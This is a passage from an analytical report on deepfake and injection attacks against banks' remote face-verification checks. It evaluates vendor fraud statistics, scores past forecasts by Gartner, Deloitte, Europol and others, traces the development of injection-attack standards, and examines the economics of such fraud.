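Vendors have the only large samples, and without them there would be little evidence beyond a few court cases. A police force may learn of a few dozen fraudulent applications, while Entrust examines more than a billion checks in a year and can see attacks on many institutions at once.

A consistent series can also show the direction of change even when its level is wrong. Suppose a vendor catches an unknown but constant share *d* of attacks, and the true number of attacks goes from *A* to *B*. The detected number goes from *dA* to *dB*, so it grows by the same factor, *B*/*A*, as the true number, whether *d* is 20% or 90%.

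In practice, the share of attacks a detector catches changes as vendors improve their detectors and attackers try to evade them. But if a detector has changed little over a few months, a doubling in the attacks it finds is good evidence that attacks have increased. Entrust's monthly injection rates are among the better evidence because they use one measure over two years and divide by the number of checks, so growth in Entrust's business can't inflate them. The sudden rise in 2024 was probably real, though a new detector could also have caused it.

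Agreement between vendors is slightly stronger evidence. Sumsub's overall fraud rate fell in 2025. Entrust reports that document fraud fell from 3.1% to 2.5% of checks in the year to August 2026, and that fraud rates at traditional banks are 81% lower than in 2024. Both companies report that a larger share of the remaining fraud is sophisticated. They have different customers and software, so they are unlikely to have made the same technical mistake.

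The vendors have similar commercial interests. A company that sells fraud prevention can benefit from reporting a fall in fraud, because it can claim that its product works. Entrust, for example, credits the decline at banks to sustained investment in identity checks. The falling rates are therefore not necessarily admissions against interest. "Less fraud, but more sophisticated" is a convenient finding for a vendor because it suggests that customers should keep what they have and buy something newer as well.

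Vendors with different products also disagree about which methods work. iProov, which sells a passive system, argues that active liveness detection is vulnerable because attackers can reproduce the movements users are told to make. Entrust sells an active system and describes it as highly effective. Each company draws on its own data, and an outsider can't tell from the published percentages which is right.

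Vendors could make their figures much more useful without revealing anything that would help criminals. They could publish counts alongside percentages, and mark the dates when they changed a detector. They could also run the current detector on stored images from earlier years to show how much of a rise came from better detection.

The missed attacks are harder to count, but a bank could estimate them by having investigators re-examine a random sample of the applications it accepted. If they found 5 frauds among 10,000, the bank could estimate that about 0.05% of its accepted applications were fraudulent, plus any the investigators missed. FinCEN describes banks doing an informal version of this when they review accounts a second time, but they choose many of those accounts because something already looks wrong.

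## Published forecasts of deepfake fraud and how they turned out

Experts have published forecasts about AI-enabled impersonation since at least 2018. The main evidence for checking these forecasts is the patchy set of cases and fraud counts described so far, and many of the forecasts are too vague to check strictly.

### How to score a forecast

Scoring a forecast requires the exact claim, the date of the forecast, its deadline, the criteria for judging it true, and the current evidence. If nobody can say what would have made a forecast false, it is unresolvable rather than wrong. For example, a Biometric Update headline cited Deloitte as the source for a forecast that deepfake financial fraud would "surge" over the next 12 months. This forecast has a deadline but no threshold for distinguishing a surge from an ordinary increase.

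Some forecasts come true without showing much skill. The claim may already have been true when it was published, or a simple rule such as "the trend will continue" may have predicted the outcome just as well. If fraud has risen by 20% a year for five years and then rises by 20% again, someone who predicted that AI would cause that increase deserves no credit for understanding AI.

### The 2018 report on malicious use

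*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) covered technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. Its 26 authors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, and drew on a 2017 workshop in Oxford.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", a report published in February 2018, said there was no obvious reason why synthetic speech could not become indistinguishable from real recordings, which would open new ways to impersonate people. It also said chatbots might "perhaps eventually masquerade visually as another person in a video chat". Criminals have since used both voice and video impersonation. By early 2022, they had used a fake voice to get an employee to transfer $35 million, in a case later cited by Europol, the European Union's police agency. The fake video meeting that cost Arup about $26 million took place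 in January 2024, almost six years after the report.

However, these predictions cannot be judged right or wrong. The five-year timeframe applied to the technology, not its criminal use, "perhaps eventually" sets no deadline, and Brundage and colleagues wrote that their scenarios were "not intended to be definitive forecasts". Their general predictions were also conditional on a lack of adequate defences. If an attack stayed rare, they could have been wrong about the attack or right about the value of defending against it.

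None of the report's digital security scenarios involves a fake face in a bank's identity check. Its closest forecast is a general one, that attackers would increasingly exploit weaknesses in AI systems, which would include fooling a face matcher. The Shanghai tax fraudsters began operating the year the report came out, so criminals may have been fooling face matchers almost as soon as it was published.

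Brundage and colleagues also cite an expert survey from Black Hat, a computer security conference, in which 62% of the attendees who responded believed that attackers would use AI within the next 12 months. The forecast has a deadline, but it covers any kind of attack, and Brundage and colleagues pointed out that it is hard to tell whether a successful attack used AI, human labour or simple automation. The 62% is the share of respondents who agreed, and each of them could have been 55% sure or 99% sure.

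### The ranking of AI crimes at University College London

In February 2019, University College London (UCL) held a two-day workshop to rank crimes that AI might make possible over the next 15 years. The results came out in 2020. Of the 31 participants, 14 came from universities, 10 from the public sector and 7 from companies, including iProov, which sells liveness detection.

The participants worked in groups of four to six and judged each crime on four scales: harm, criminal profit, achievability and difficulty of defeat. For each scale, a group placed the crimes on a grid with seven columns, which had room for 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1 crimes. A group could therefore put only one crime at each extreme. The organisers scored the columns from −3 to +3, averaged the groups' scores, put the four scales on a common footing and combined them:

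severity = the smaller of (achievability + difficulty of defeat) and (harm + profit)

A crime had to be both feasible and damaging to rank highly. For example, a hypothetical crime that scores +2 on the first sum and −1 on the second gets −1, however easy it is to commit.

Impersonation by audio or video ranked first among 18 crimes. The participants rated "tricking face recognition" separately, and it ranked in the middle group. They rated its harm and profit below average because they expected it to lead mostly to small-scale crimes.

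This forecast is the most interesting of the early ones for remote face checks because it separates two things that people now often group together as "deepfake fraud". The known cases fit its ordering well, since Arup's loss was much larger than the direct losses in the Hong Kong loan and ABN AMRO cases. But criminals also used the ABN AMRO accounts for other frauds, so the direct losses understate the harm.

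The participants also expected impersonation for money to be easier against individuals than institutions. Arup's loss shows that institutions can also lose a great deal, but one case doesn't show that they are easier targets than individuals.

This kind of ranking can't be checked for size or timing. The grid forced every group to put something at the top, even if the group thought all the crimes were unlikely. The 15-year period also doesn't end until 2034.

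### Europol's 2022 report

Europol's *Facing reality?* (2022) concluded that criminals were "highly likely" to make increasing use of deepfakes "in the months and years ahead". The report drew partly on exercises in which more than 80 law enforcement experts discussed trends up to 2030.

Europol's forecast was right about the direction. Biometric Update's *Generative AI lowering barrier to digital crime* reports that Europol's later threat assessment described cloned voices and live video deepfakes as driving new forms of fraud, extortion and identity theft. But that assessment comes from the same agency that made the forecast. The forecast was also safe, since any increase from a low level would have made it correct.

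Europol listed fooling "know your customer" checks among the crimes that deepfakes could help with. The Shanghai case had been in the newspapers for a year by then, so people already knew that criminals could get past a remote face check with fake video. Europol was more prescient about documents, warning that criminals could merge two people's faces in one photograph and that there was no reliable way to detect it. Two of the Hong Kong groups later got accounts by using merged faces on lost identity cards.

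Europol was more hopeful about defences. It thought people could still spot the vast majority of deepfakes by careful inspection, and that police were well placed to adapt because they had always dealt with fake evidence. It also recommended asking people to perform random, complicated actions on live video. The attack studies described earlier give that advice only mixed support.

### Gartner's 30% of enterprises

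In February 2024, the research and advisory company Gartner (2024) predicted that by 2026, deepfake attacks would lead 30% of enterprises to stop considering face-biometric identity checks "reliable in isolation". The forecast includes a number and a year, so it looks easy to score.

In February 2024, Gartner forecast that by 2026, 30% of enterprises would no longer consider face-based identity checks reliable in isolation. The forecast is hard to check because several of its terms are loose. "By 2026" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. "Enterprises" could mean all large organisations or only those that use face checks. "In isolation" could mean a selfie with no document check, or a whole remote identity check with no other evidence of fraud. Many security managers might have agreed even in 2023 that no single check is reliable by itself. If 30% already thought so in February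 2024, the forecast was true when Gartner made it. Gartner's announcement gives no starting figure and doesn't explain where the 30% came from.

Gartner surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders about deepfakes between March and May 2025. Gartner (2025) reports that 62% of organisations had experienced a deepfake attack that involved deceiving people or exploiting automated processes. Gartner's *Why CIOs Can’t Ignore the Rising Tide of Deepfake Attacks* (2025) adds that 43% had at least one incident in an audio call and 37% in a video call.

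These figures don't settle the forecast, because they count attacks and not opinions about face checks. A company whose finance department received a fake call from the boss may still trust its selfie check, and a company that nobody has attacked may not. The survey was large enough to have answered the question, though. If 30% of 302 respondents had said they no longer trusted face checks in isolation, the margin of error would have been about 5 percentage points:

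1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 302) ≈ 0.052

The forecast is unresolved with less than a month of 2026 left, though a later survey could still resolve it. Daon's *Deepfake Identity Threats* cites another Gartner report on deepfakes and face biometrics, published in May 2026.

Gartner's technical reasoning has held up better than its numerical forecast can. Its analyst Akif Khan said that the standards for testing liveness detection did not cover injection attacks, which was true of the ISO/IEC standard. He recommended combining liveness detection with injection detection and image inspection, and NIST asked for much the same combination in its 2025 guidelines.

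The forecast also became more dramatic as others repeated it. iTnews' *Traditional identity verification unusable by 2026* reports that 30% of companies would doubt the technology, but its headline describes the technology itself as unusable. Digital Watch's *Why detecting deepfakes is no longer enough to stay secure* repeats the prediction next to figures from Entrust's 2026 report, without assessing whether it had come true.

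### Deloitte's $40 billion

In May 2024, Deloitte predicted that generative AI could push US fraud losses as high as $40 billion by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. Deloitte gave a generative AI risk score to each of the 26 types of fraud that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center tracked. It then used past trends and its own judgement to assume growth rates for the different types in conservative, base and aggressive scenarios. Its article doesn't list the scores or growth rates.

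Deloitte's $40 billion forecast is the top of its range. The base scenario was $30 billion, according to The Daily Hodl (2024), and the conservative one was about $22 billion, according to Biometric Update. Deloitte gives the growth rate for its $40 billion figure as 32% a year, but going from $12.3 billion to $40 billion in four years requires growth of 34% a year. At 32%, the total would be about $37 billion.

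The larger problem is that Deloitte was probably forecasting total reported fraud, with AI as a reason for its growth, while many readers would take the $40 billion to mean fraud committed with AI. Deloitte's starting point is 98% of the $12.5 billion in losses that people reported to the FBI in 2023 for internet crime of every kind, and AI can't plausibly have been involved in nearly all of those losses.

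On that reading, the forecast has been fairly accurate so far. The table shows the 2025 losses each scenario implies, assuming a constant growth rate.

| | 2025 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative scenario | $16.5 billion | $22 billion |
| Base scenario | $19.2 billion | $30 billion |
| Aggressive scenario | $22.2 billion | $40 billion |
| All losses reported to the FBI | $20.9 billion | not yet known |

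The actual figure for 2025, from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), lies between the base and aggressive scenarios and is 26% higher than the 2024 figure. At that growth rate, the total would reach about $33 billion in 2027. Reaching $40 billion by then would take growth of 38% a year.

If the forecast meant only fraud that used AI, recorded losses are far below it. The FBI received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all reported losses. Those losses would have to grow 45-fold in two years to reach $40 billion. The FBI warns that many victims don't realise AI was involved, so the true figure is probably higher, although some victims may wrongly suspect AI. Even ten times the recorded amount would be less than $9 billion.

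Even if losses reached $40 billion in 2027, as in Deloitte's most alarming scenario, that would not show that AI had caused the increase. Reported losses rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $12.5 billion in 2023, or about 44% a year, and today's generative tools weren't widely available for most of that time. Extending that trend, without considering AI, would have given a forecast of more than $50 billion for 2027.

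Deloitte also estimated that losses to email fraud using generative AI "could total" about $11.5 billion by 2027 in the aggressive scenario. Reported losses to all business email fraud were about $2.7 billion in 2022 and $3.0 billion in 2025, and the FBI linked only $30 million of the 2025 losses to AI. If Deloitte meant $11.5 billion in a single year, total losses to business email fraud would have to nearly quadruple between 2025 and 2027. If it meant a running total, email fraud without AI would reach $12 billion in four years at $3 billion a year. *AI-powered fraud could cost firms USD $11.5 billion by 2027* (Watson, 2025) gives the same number as a worldwide projection.

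Very little of this concerns remote face checks. Investment scams account for $632 million (71%) of the AI-related losses in the FBI figures, and identity theft accounts for $1.6 million (0.2%). The identity theft figure could be much too low, because banks that lose money on accounts opened with fake faces may not report it to the FBI's complaint centre. Even so, Deloitte's forecast could turn out exactly right if no one ever defeated a liveness check.

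A later Deloitte forecast is easier to score because it covers only fraud in which the victim authorises the payment and uses 20 categories from the Federal Trade Commission's consumer complaint data. In the baseline scenario, losses rise from an estimated $8.3 billion in 2024 to $14.9 billion in 2028, or 16% a year. The aggressive scenario reaches $18.2 billion. The forecast measures something narrower than the $40 billion figure, so it isn't a revision, but this time Deloitte gives the baseline first. It also provides little information about face checks.

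### Alarming and milder forecasts compared

| Forecast | Direction | Type of attack | Size | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | Right | Right about voices and video calls, but no scenario with bank face checks | None given | No deadline for crimes |
| UCL workshop | Right about impersonation | Separated impersonation from fooling face recognition | Relative order fits known cases | Up to 15 years, so still open |
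| Europol | Right | Right about merged faces on documents | None given | No deadline |
| Gartner | Unknown | Right that injection was a gap in the standards | Unresolved | Ends in 2026 |
| Deloitte | Right for total losses | Mostly scams, not face checks | On course for total losses, far off for AI-labelled losses | Ends in 2027 |

The forecasters were best at predicting the direction of change, which was also the easiest part. They often named the right type of attack, but usually in a long list of possibilities. They deserve little credit for their forecasts of size, and even less for their forecasts of timing.

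Milder forecasts weren't consistently more accurate. The UCL participants seem to have been right to expect modest direct gains from fooling face recognition. But Deloitte's conservative scenario looks too low if it refers to total losses, because the 2025 total was already within about 5% of the scenario's $22 billion figure for 2027.

### Which forecasts people remember

A forecast that came true is more likely to end up in a collection like this one than one that didn't. For example, if 40 experts each made one prediction and 10 were right, but later writers quoted eight of the successes and two of the failures, readers would see a success rate of 80% when the real one was 25%.

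A less famous list from the same period gives some idea of the effect. INTERPOL's *Artificial Intelligence and law enforcement challenges and opportunities* describes a meeting in November 2020 with more than 600 participants from some 80 countries. Its opening summary lists three probable future crimes: disrupting AI-controlled systems, writing fake news with AI, and using driverless systems as weapons. All three were also in the UCL workshop's top six, but the summary doesn't mention impersonation, which the workshop ranked first. Someone looking for early warnings after the Arup fraud would pick the UCL list over INTERPOL's.

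Hindsight also makes the 2018 remark by Brundage and colleagues about video chats look like a description of the Arup fraud. The remark was half a sentence in a long report that also covered drones, hacking and propaganda.

Selective attention probably distorts the record. People quote the warnings that came true, which makes forecasters look better at predicting the direction of change. The most extreme numbers also get the most attention, which may make forecasters look worse at predicting the size of the change. Deloitte, for example, put $40 billion in its opening paragraphs and made its $30 billion base scenario much less prominent.

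The forecasts aren't independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Europol cited the UCL ranking to support its own concern. Some of the forecasters also had a commercial interest in the subject. iProov took part in the UCL workshop, and Gartner and Deloitte advise companies on such risks. The forecasts may still be right, but few of the people involved had a commercial reason to predict that little would happen.

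A fairer test would fix the list of forecasts before anyone looked at the outcomes. The UCL exercise partly allows this because the organisers published all 18 ratings, including the low ones. Future forecasts could also name the source that will settle them, as questions on forecasting platforms do. One such question would be, "Will the FBI's report for 2027 give losses of more than $5 billion for complaints that it labels as AI-related?" People could still argue about whether the label is accurate, but not about whether the forecast was right. An equivalent question about defeated liveness checks would be harder to write, because none of the national fraud statistics described earlier counts them separately.

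## How much warning defenders had and when standards caught up

None of those forecasts gave banks a date by which to expect fake video in their own face checks. But defenders could also learn about the attack from research, crimes against other organisations and official warnings. These have dates, so we can work out how long defenders had to prepare.

### From demonstration to crime to standard

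The table lists the earliest known events of each kind and some later events that show how the response developed. Someone may still find earlier examples.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2016 | Researchers fool commercial face checks with a computer-generated moving face |
| Between 2018 and January 2021 | Tax fraudsters in Shanghai first use fake video against a government face check |
| 1 March 2021 | France publishes the first official requirement to test for injection |
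| 30 March 2021 | A Chinese newspaper reports the Shanghai case |
| January 2022 | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes a report on attacks against remote identity checks |
| 2022 | Li and colleagues publish the first systematic test of live services |
| November 2024 | FinCEN sends US banks an alert about deepfakes |
| 26 November 2024 | CEN publishes the first standard devoted to testing injection defences |
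| July 2025 | NIST publishes requirements on injection |
| June 2026 | India's home ministry issues an advisory |

In 2016, Yi Xu and colleagues at the University of North Carolina built a moving model of a person's face from ordinary photographs and showed it to the camera on a screen. This was a presentation attack, whereas the Shanghai group injected its video. Li and colleagues tested injection, but not until 2022. The intervals therefore depend on whether the 2016 or the 2022 work counts as the demonstration.

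| Interval | From the 2016 demonstration | From the 2022 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration to crime | about 1½ to 4½ years | minus 1 to minus 5 years |
| Demonstration to CEN's standard | about 8 years | about 2 to 3 years |
| Crime to CEN's standard | about 4 to 7 years | about 4 to 7 years |

The 2022 tests are the better starting point for measuring defender lead time because they used the same kind of attack as the crime. By that measure the lead time was negative. Prosecutors announced the Shanghai case in January 2021, so the crime came at least a year before the tests, even if the group adopted fake video only in its last few weeks.

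The 2016 demonstration stands out now because it resembles the later crime, but a security team in 2016 would have seen it as one of many attacks on face recognition. If the team had responded by improving its screen detection, its system would still have been open to injection.

Banks had more warning than the Chinese tax authority did, because they could learn from its loss. In the earliest well-documented financial case, the Hong Kong group used AI-generated images in loan applications sometime between September 2022 and July 2023, 17 to 28 months after newspapers reported the Shanghai fraud. The group may not have injected its images, so this is only a rough estimate of how much warning lenders had.

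### How injection became a separate problem

Specialists knew where an injection attack would happen long before they had a standard test for it. *Virtual camera detection* (Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers had proposed a model of the weak points in a biometric system by 2001. The ISO/IEC framework for presentation attacks shows nine such points, as CEN explains, but that series of standards covers only the first, the camera. Injection happens at the second, where data leave the camera. Injection was a smaller worry when the organisation owned the camera, as at a border gate, but in a remote check the applicant usually owns it.

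Biometric Update and Goode Intelligence's *2026 Injection Attack Detection Market Report & Buyer's Guide* (2026) credits iProov with warning about injection as early as 2020 and another vendor, BioID, with a similar warning in 2022. Germany's BSI was examining the problem in 2021, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*.

France went furthest with ANSSI's *Remote identity verification service providers* (2021). To get a French certificate, a provider must treat the injection of false photographs or videos as a risk, test its defences at least once a year, and measure how often they miss attacks and reject genuine users. If the results fall short of its own stated rates, the provider must tell ANSSI immediately. When applicants use their own phones, checks that run on the phone may not count towards accepting them.

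ANSSI published these rules four weeks before the newspaper reports about Shanghai, and it had circulated a draft in November 2020. The agency evidently took injection seriously without a famous crime to prompt it. If we count the French rules as the official response instead of CEN's standard, the gap between the crime and the response shrinks to between two months and just over three years.

The rules had a practical weakness because ANSSI had no injection standard to cite, so it recommended the ISO/IEC presentation attack standard for tests of altered faces. To partly fill the gap, ANSSI's *Centres d'évaluation des services de vérification d'identité à distance* (2021) requires the centres that test biometric software to be able to carry out injection attacks themselves, and ANSSI audits their competence to do so.

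A French bank could choose a provider without the certificate, but choosing a certified one could save it work. According to *What is a Remote Identity Verification Provider (PVID)?*, a page from LSTI, which assesses providers, a bank that uses a certified service can skip some extra checks, such as asking a new customer for a transfer from an existing EU account.

By July 2023, France had required testing against injection attacks for more than two years, yet a notice that month promoting the vendor iProov's report *How can financial institutions safeguard against deepfakes* said no benchmark tests or accreditations existed for them. The claim was closer to the truth outside France. In January 2022, Biometric Update's *Attacks, countermeasures and pulses of blood in remote identity proofing* had more accurately reported that Europe had no harmonised certification or benchmarks, but that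 some countries had national standards.

### What the new standards require

CEN's specification, CEN/TS 18099, separates the attack method (how the false data get into the system) from the attack instrument (the false image or video). A bank's defences can look for either, for example by checking whether a video came from a real camera or whether the face in it is synthetic. Testers can evaluate the detector alone or the whole system, and they also run tests with genuine users. They rate attacks by factors such as the time, expertise and equipment required.

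Injection tests cover two levels of protection, "substantial" and "high". According to Biometric Update and Goode Intelligence, iBeta expects a test to take 25 business days at the "substantial" level and at least 30 at the "high" level. iBeta's most demanding presentation test allows 56 hours for each type of attack, so an injection test is a much larger undertaking.

CEN approved the specification for provisional use in October 2024, initially for three years. After two years, which is about now, CEN asks its members whether to make it a full European standard.

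The international version, ISO/IEC 25456, is still unfinished. ISO took up the project after a vote that closed on 25 December 2024, according to Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way*. Injection is a problem for both biometrics and information security, so ISO had to form a joint group from two committees with different approaches. The group started from CEN's specification.

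Sources disagree about how far the project has got. ISO's project page lists the document as a working draft whose comment period has closed, while Biometric Update and Goode Intelligence report that it has become a committee draft, a later stage. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) gives 2027 as the planned publication year. But in February 2026 the laboratory Ingenium expected the standard to need almost two more years to mature, according to Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved Ingenium spotlights biometric injection attacks and IAD assurance*. Even if the standard appears at the start of 2027, that will be about six years after prosecutors announced the Shanghai case.

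NIST's revised guidelines, SP 800-63-4, include a section on injection and forged media. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* lists injection as a separate threat from identity theft and falsified documents. It doesn't treat AI as a threat of its own, on the grounds that AI is a tool for carrying out or scaling up the other attacks.

In addition to the sensor checks and image analysis described earlier, NIST requires providers to test their image-analysis software on both forged and genuine media. Providers must record which forgeries they tried and how often the software missed them, and share these figures on request with organisations that rely on the service. Staff who conduct live video interviews must learn the signs of manipulated video and make unpredictable requests of the interviewee. NIST recommends, but does not require, verifying that the camera or device is genuine.

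NIST sets a maximum miss rate for presentation attacks but not for injected media. A provider could therefore miss many forgeries and still comply with the testing rule, as long as it recorded the result. It would be up to a private bank to ask for the miss rate and decide whether it was acceptable, and NIST's guidelines don't require the bank to do either.

Europe is making tests compulsory for some providers. According to ANSSI and BSI's *Remote Identity Proofing for EUDI Wallet Onboarding*, the European standards body ETSI will require testing to CEN's specification from the end of 2026. The requirement falls under ETSI's rules for identity checks by trust services, such as companies that issue electronic signatures. Biometric Update's *IAD testing set to take off as QTSP deadline passes* reports that a provider will also need certification at the high level to issue credentials to the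 EU's new digital identity wallets.

These tests concern faces. In July 2025, ANSSI and BSI still knew of no standard for testing defences against false identity documents in a video check. They recommended reading the document's chip where the law allows it. Two of the Hong Kong groups got their accounts with altered cards, so a bank could meet the new face standard and still be open to that fraud.

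### How well the new defences work

One defence is to detect software that imitates a camera. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues, of the vendor Verigram, tested this on 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks. They used 60% of the sessions to train the detector, 20% to check it during development and 20% for the final test. The table shows the results at three settings.

| Attacks missed | Genuine sessions rejected |
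|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 1% | 68.3% |
| 0.1% | 91.7% |

At the most lenient setting, the detector would reject about one genuine customer in seven and still miss a tenth of attacks. At the middle setting, it would reject two in three genuine customers. The bottom row is less reliable than it looks because the final test contained only about 560 attacks, and 0.1% of those is roughly half an attack.

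Kurmankhojayev and colleagues don't propose using the detector alone. If the detector and a separate liveness check each missed 10% of attacks, and their errors were independent, 1% would get past both. But the second check can't bring back genuine customers whom the first has rejected. A bank could send them to manual review instead, but that would cost money and staff could make mistakes too. The researchers also report that training on more data noticeably improved the results, though they give no figures.

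Commercial products may do far better. iProov claims in *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness* that its product blocked every injection attempt in 40 days of independent testing, with a false rejection rate of 1.3%. But iProov doesn't give the number of attempts, so one can't calculate an upper bound on the true miss rate, as one can for iBeta's presentation tests. The result also isn't directly comparable with that of Verigram's detector, because iProov reports on a complete product, while Kurmankhojayev and colleagues tested a single component.

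A few other companies have passed tests to CEN's specification. According to Biometric Update and Goode Intelligence, the French company Unissey was the first to pass, in late 2024, and Keyless was the first to reach the high level, in August 2025. These results show that some products can withstand a skilled tester for several weeks, but not how many banks use them. Vendors that failed have no reason to announce it.

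### Why the response took years

Officials were still issuing warnings more than five years after the newspaper reports about Shanghai. On 11 June, IANS's *AI Deepfakes Threaten Financial Systems* (2026) reported an advisory from a cybercrime unit of India's Ministry of Home Affairs. The unit warned that criminals might use deepfakes to get past liveness and video identity checks, and recommended that financial firms add deepfake detection when they take on customers. It cited "observed threat trends" and stressed that the advisory didn't imply a compromise of any particular organisation, so the advisory is better evidence of official concern than of successful attacks in India.

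Some of the numbers also grew as they were repeated. Biometric Update and Goode Intelligence forecast about 301 million injection attempts in 2028 and more than 4 billion checks for injection. The following month, Biometric Update reported the second figure as more than 4 billion attacks.

Banks' buying habits probably caused some of the delay. In Biometric Update's *Injection attack detection critical to digital security yet often misunderstood*, Victor Mendez, the chief marketing officer of Verifyo, complains that most buyers' checklists include the question "do you have liveness?" but nothing about injection. This is his impression, not a survey finding. Long contracts would make the problem worse. A bank that signed a five-year contract in early 2021 might not have reviewed its checklist until 2026.

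Certificates for older attacks made it easier to overlook the gap. According to Biometric Update and Goode Intelligence, the lack of a mature injection standard helped create a market in which some vendors sell presentation attack detection as a defence against injection. Li and colleagues had already shown the danger in 2022, when most of their deepfakes got past a certified vendor. The testing laboratory iBeta introduced its most difficult mask test in June 2025 and began testing for injection only a year later. NIST's accreditation programme for laboratories still doesn't cover injection, because it applies to ISO standards and ISO hasn't finished its injection standard.

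The wrongful rejection of genuine customers may be the hardest obstacle to remove. Verigram's results suggest that an immature detector on a strict setting can reject many of them. A bank that had seen no confirmed injection attacks would have had little reason to accept this, and a better standard wouldn't have given it one.

Secrecy made it harder for banks to know whether they were at risk. Banks rarely publish losses from defeated face checks, and ANSSI requires providers to keep their test plans and results confidential. This is reasonable because a public list of weaknesses would help criminals, but a bank that hears of no losses elsewhere may conclude that there aren't any. The German government had reasoned similarly about Video-Ident.

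The dates of standards may exaggerate how late defences arrived, because companies can build them without waiting for a standard. Unissey passed its test around when CEN published the specification, so it must have developed its defences earlier. BioID added deepfake detection to its liveness product in 2023. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues report that companies already use camera-detection methods widely, though researchers have published very little about them. Entrust's figures for injection attacks go back to 2023, so it could detect at least some of them by then.

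Some banks therefore probably had protection years before November 2024. But tests by Li and colleagues and by Sensity show that many leading services weren't protected well enough in 2022. Outside France, banks also had no common test to tell strong private defences from weak ones. iProov was warning about injection in 2020. According to Biometric Update and Goode Intelligence, it obtained a certificate from the FIDO Alliance, an industry group, in May 2024. That scheme's criteria include injection, but the scheme doesn't specifically measure how well a product detects it. iProov completed an evaluation to CEN's specification in November 2025, about five years after its first warnings.

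## Why a working attack need not become common fraud

Researchers showed years ago that fake video could get past many face checks, yet the documented thefts are few and mostly small. Some frauds have surely gone unnoticed, but an attack can also work without being worth a criminal's time.

### Four factors, only one of them tested

One can rewrite the earlier formula for losses to allow for attempts that the document check stops before they reach the face check:

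losses = attempts × share that reach the face check × pass rate × average loss per success

Total fraud losses depend on the number of attempts, the share that pass the liveness test, and the average loss per pass after the bank's later controls. A liveness test measures only the pass rate. If a vendor halves that rate while attempts triple, total losses rise by half, provided the average loss per pass stays the same.

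*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) similarly breaks cyberattacks down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. It models nine kinds of attack and estimates that AI had already raised the total risk in seven. No single factor accounted for the increase across these attacks.

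For one of the nine, Murray and colleagues also asked nine security experts to estimate AI's effect. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attempts, than about the chance of success, partly because a probability can't exceed 1 and a number of attempts has no upper limit. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. But if the pattern holds for face checks, liveness tests measure one of the less uncertain factors.

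The general method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from a baseline estimate of the risk from attackers who make little or no use of AI. Nobody seems to have published such an estimate for remote face checks.

### The attacker's accounts

The four factors aren't independent, because criminals make more attempts when attempts are profitable. In an invented example, a gang gains an average of $100 each time it passes a face check. Its average profit per attempt is the pass rate times $100, minus the cost of the attempt.

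| Pass rate | Cost per attempt | Average gain per attempt | Profit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2.00 | $10 | $8.00 |
| 1% | $2.00 | $1 | −$1.00 |
| 1% | $0.50 | $1 | $0.50 |

A laboratory could demonstrate the attack in the second row, but a gang that relied on it would lose money. In the third row, the pass rate is the same but the attack is profitable. Cheaper attempts can therefore increase fraud without any change that a liveness test would detect.

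The gang breaks even when the pass rate equals the cost of an attempt divided by the gain from a success, which is 2% when an attempt costs $2 and 0.5% when it costs $0.50. If 300 independent attempts all fail in a laboratory test, the true pass rate is probably below 1%. That is low enough to rule out a profit at $2 per attempt, but not at $0.50. To rule out a profit at $0.50, the laboratory would need about 600 failures in a row.

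A bank can also make the attack unprofitable without improving its face check. If later controls stop 90% of the money, the average gain per successful attempt falls from $100 to $10, and the gang loses $1 per attempt even at a 10% pass rate.

Vietnam's central bank runs a control of this kind. According to Tuổi Trẻ's *Ngân hàng Nhà nước* (2026), customers stopped or cancelled transactions more than 1.5 million times after warnings from its system. This kept over 5,200 billion dong (roughly $200 million, or about $130 per transaction) out of suspected scams. Some of those payments were probably legitimate, and some customers may have paid the scammer later by another route, so the real saving could be much smaller. Viet Nam News' *Cooling-off period asked for large online transfers to curb fraud* (2026) reports a call to also impose a waiting period on such transfers.

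The real cases provide only partial figures on what fraudsters earned and spent. In the first Hong Kong case, the loans brought in only about $4,300 for each person arrested, before expenses, which is a poor return for the risk of prison. But the group also opened 54 bank accounts, and police didn't say what it earned from them.

Those accounts may have been the more valuable part. Herley (2016) argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that criminals find it much harder to turn access into money than to get access. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so a thief with a stolen password needs a money mule, who receives the transfer and sends the money on irreversibly. Each mule can be used only once or twice, so the supply of mules limits this kind of theft more than the supply of passwords does.

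An account that a criminal opens with a fake face could partly replace a money mule. If so, criminals who defeat a face check gain something scarce, and the bank's direct loss understates the value to them. The ABN AMRO case fits this, since criminals used those accounts to defraud other people.

Herley's argument also suggests that criminals should prefer companies where payments are hard to reverse. The suspected fraud rate Entrust reported for 2025 was more than four times as high at cryptocurrency companies as at traditional banks, which is consistent with this. However, these companies may also have had weaker checks or offered sign-up bonuses that attracted fraudsters.

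### Why so many attacks go unused

Most people ignore much of the security advice they receive, and most escape harm. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) argue that this is because an attack on a large population has to be profitable on average. The attacker pays for every attempt, including the failures, and usually can't tell in advance which targets are weak.

Their best-known example is a person who uses their dog's name as a bank password. Suppose that 1% of people do this, and that a program can find the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. If these are independent, the attacker gets into one account for every million people attacked. If 100 attackers have the same idea, they all get into the same accounts and have to share the money. The dog owner has a terrible password but is fairly safe, because too few other people have made the same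 mistake.

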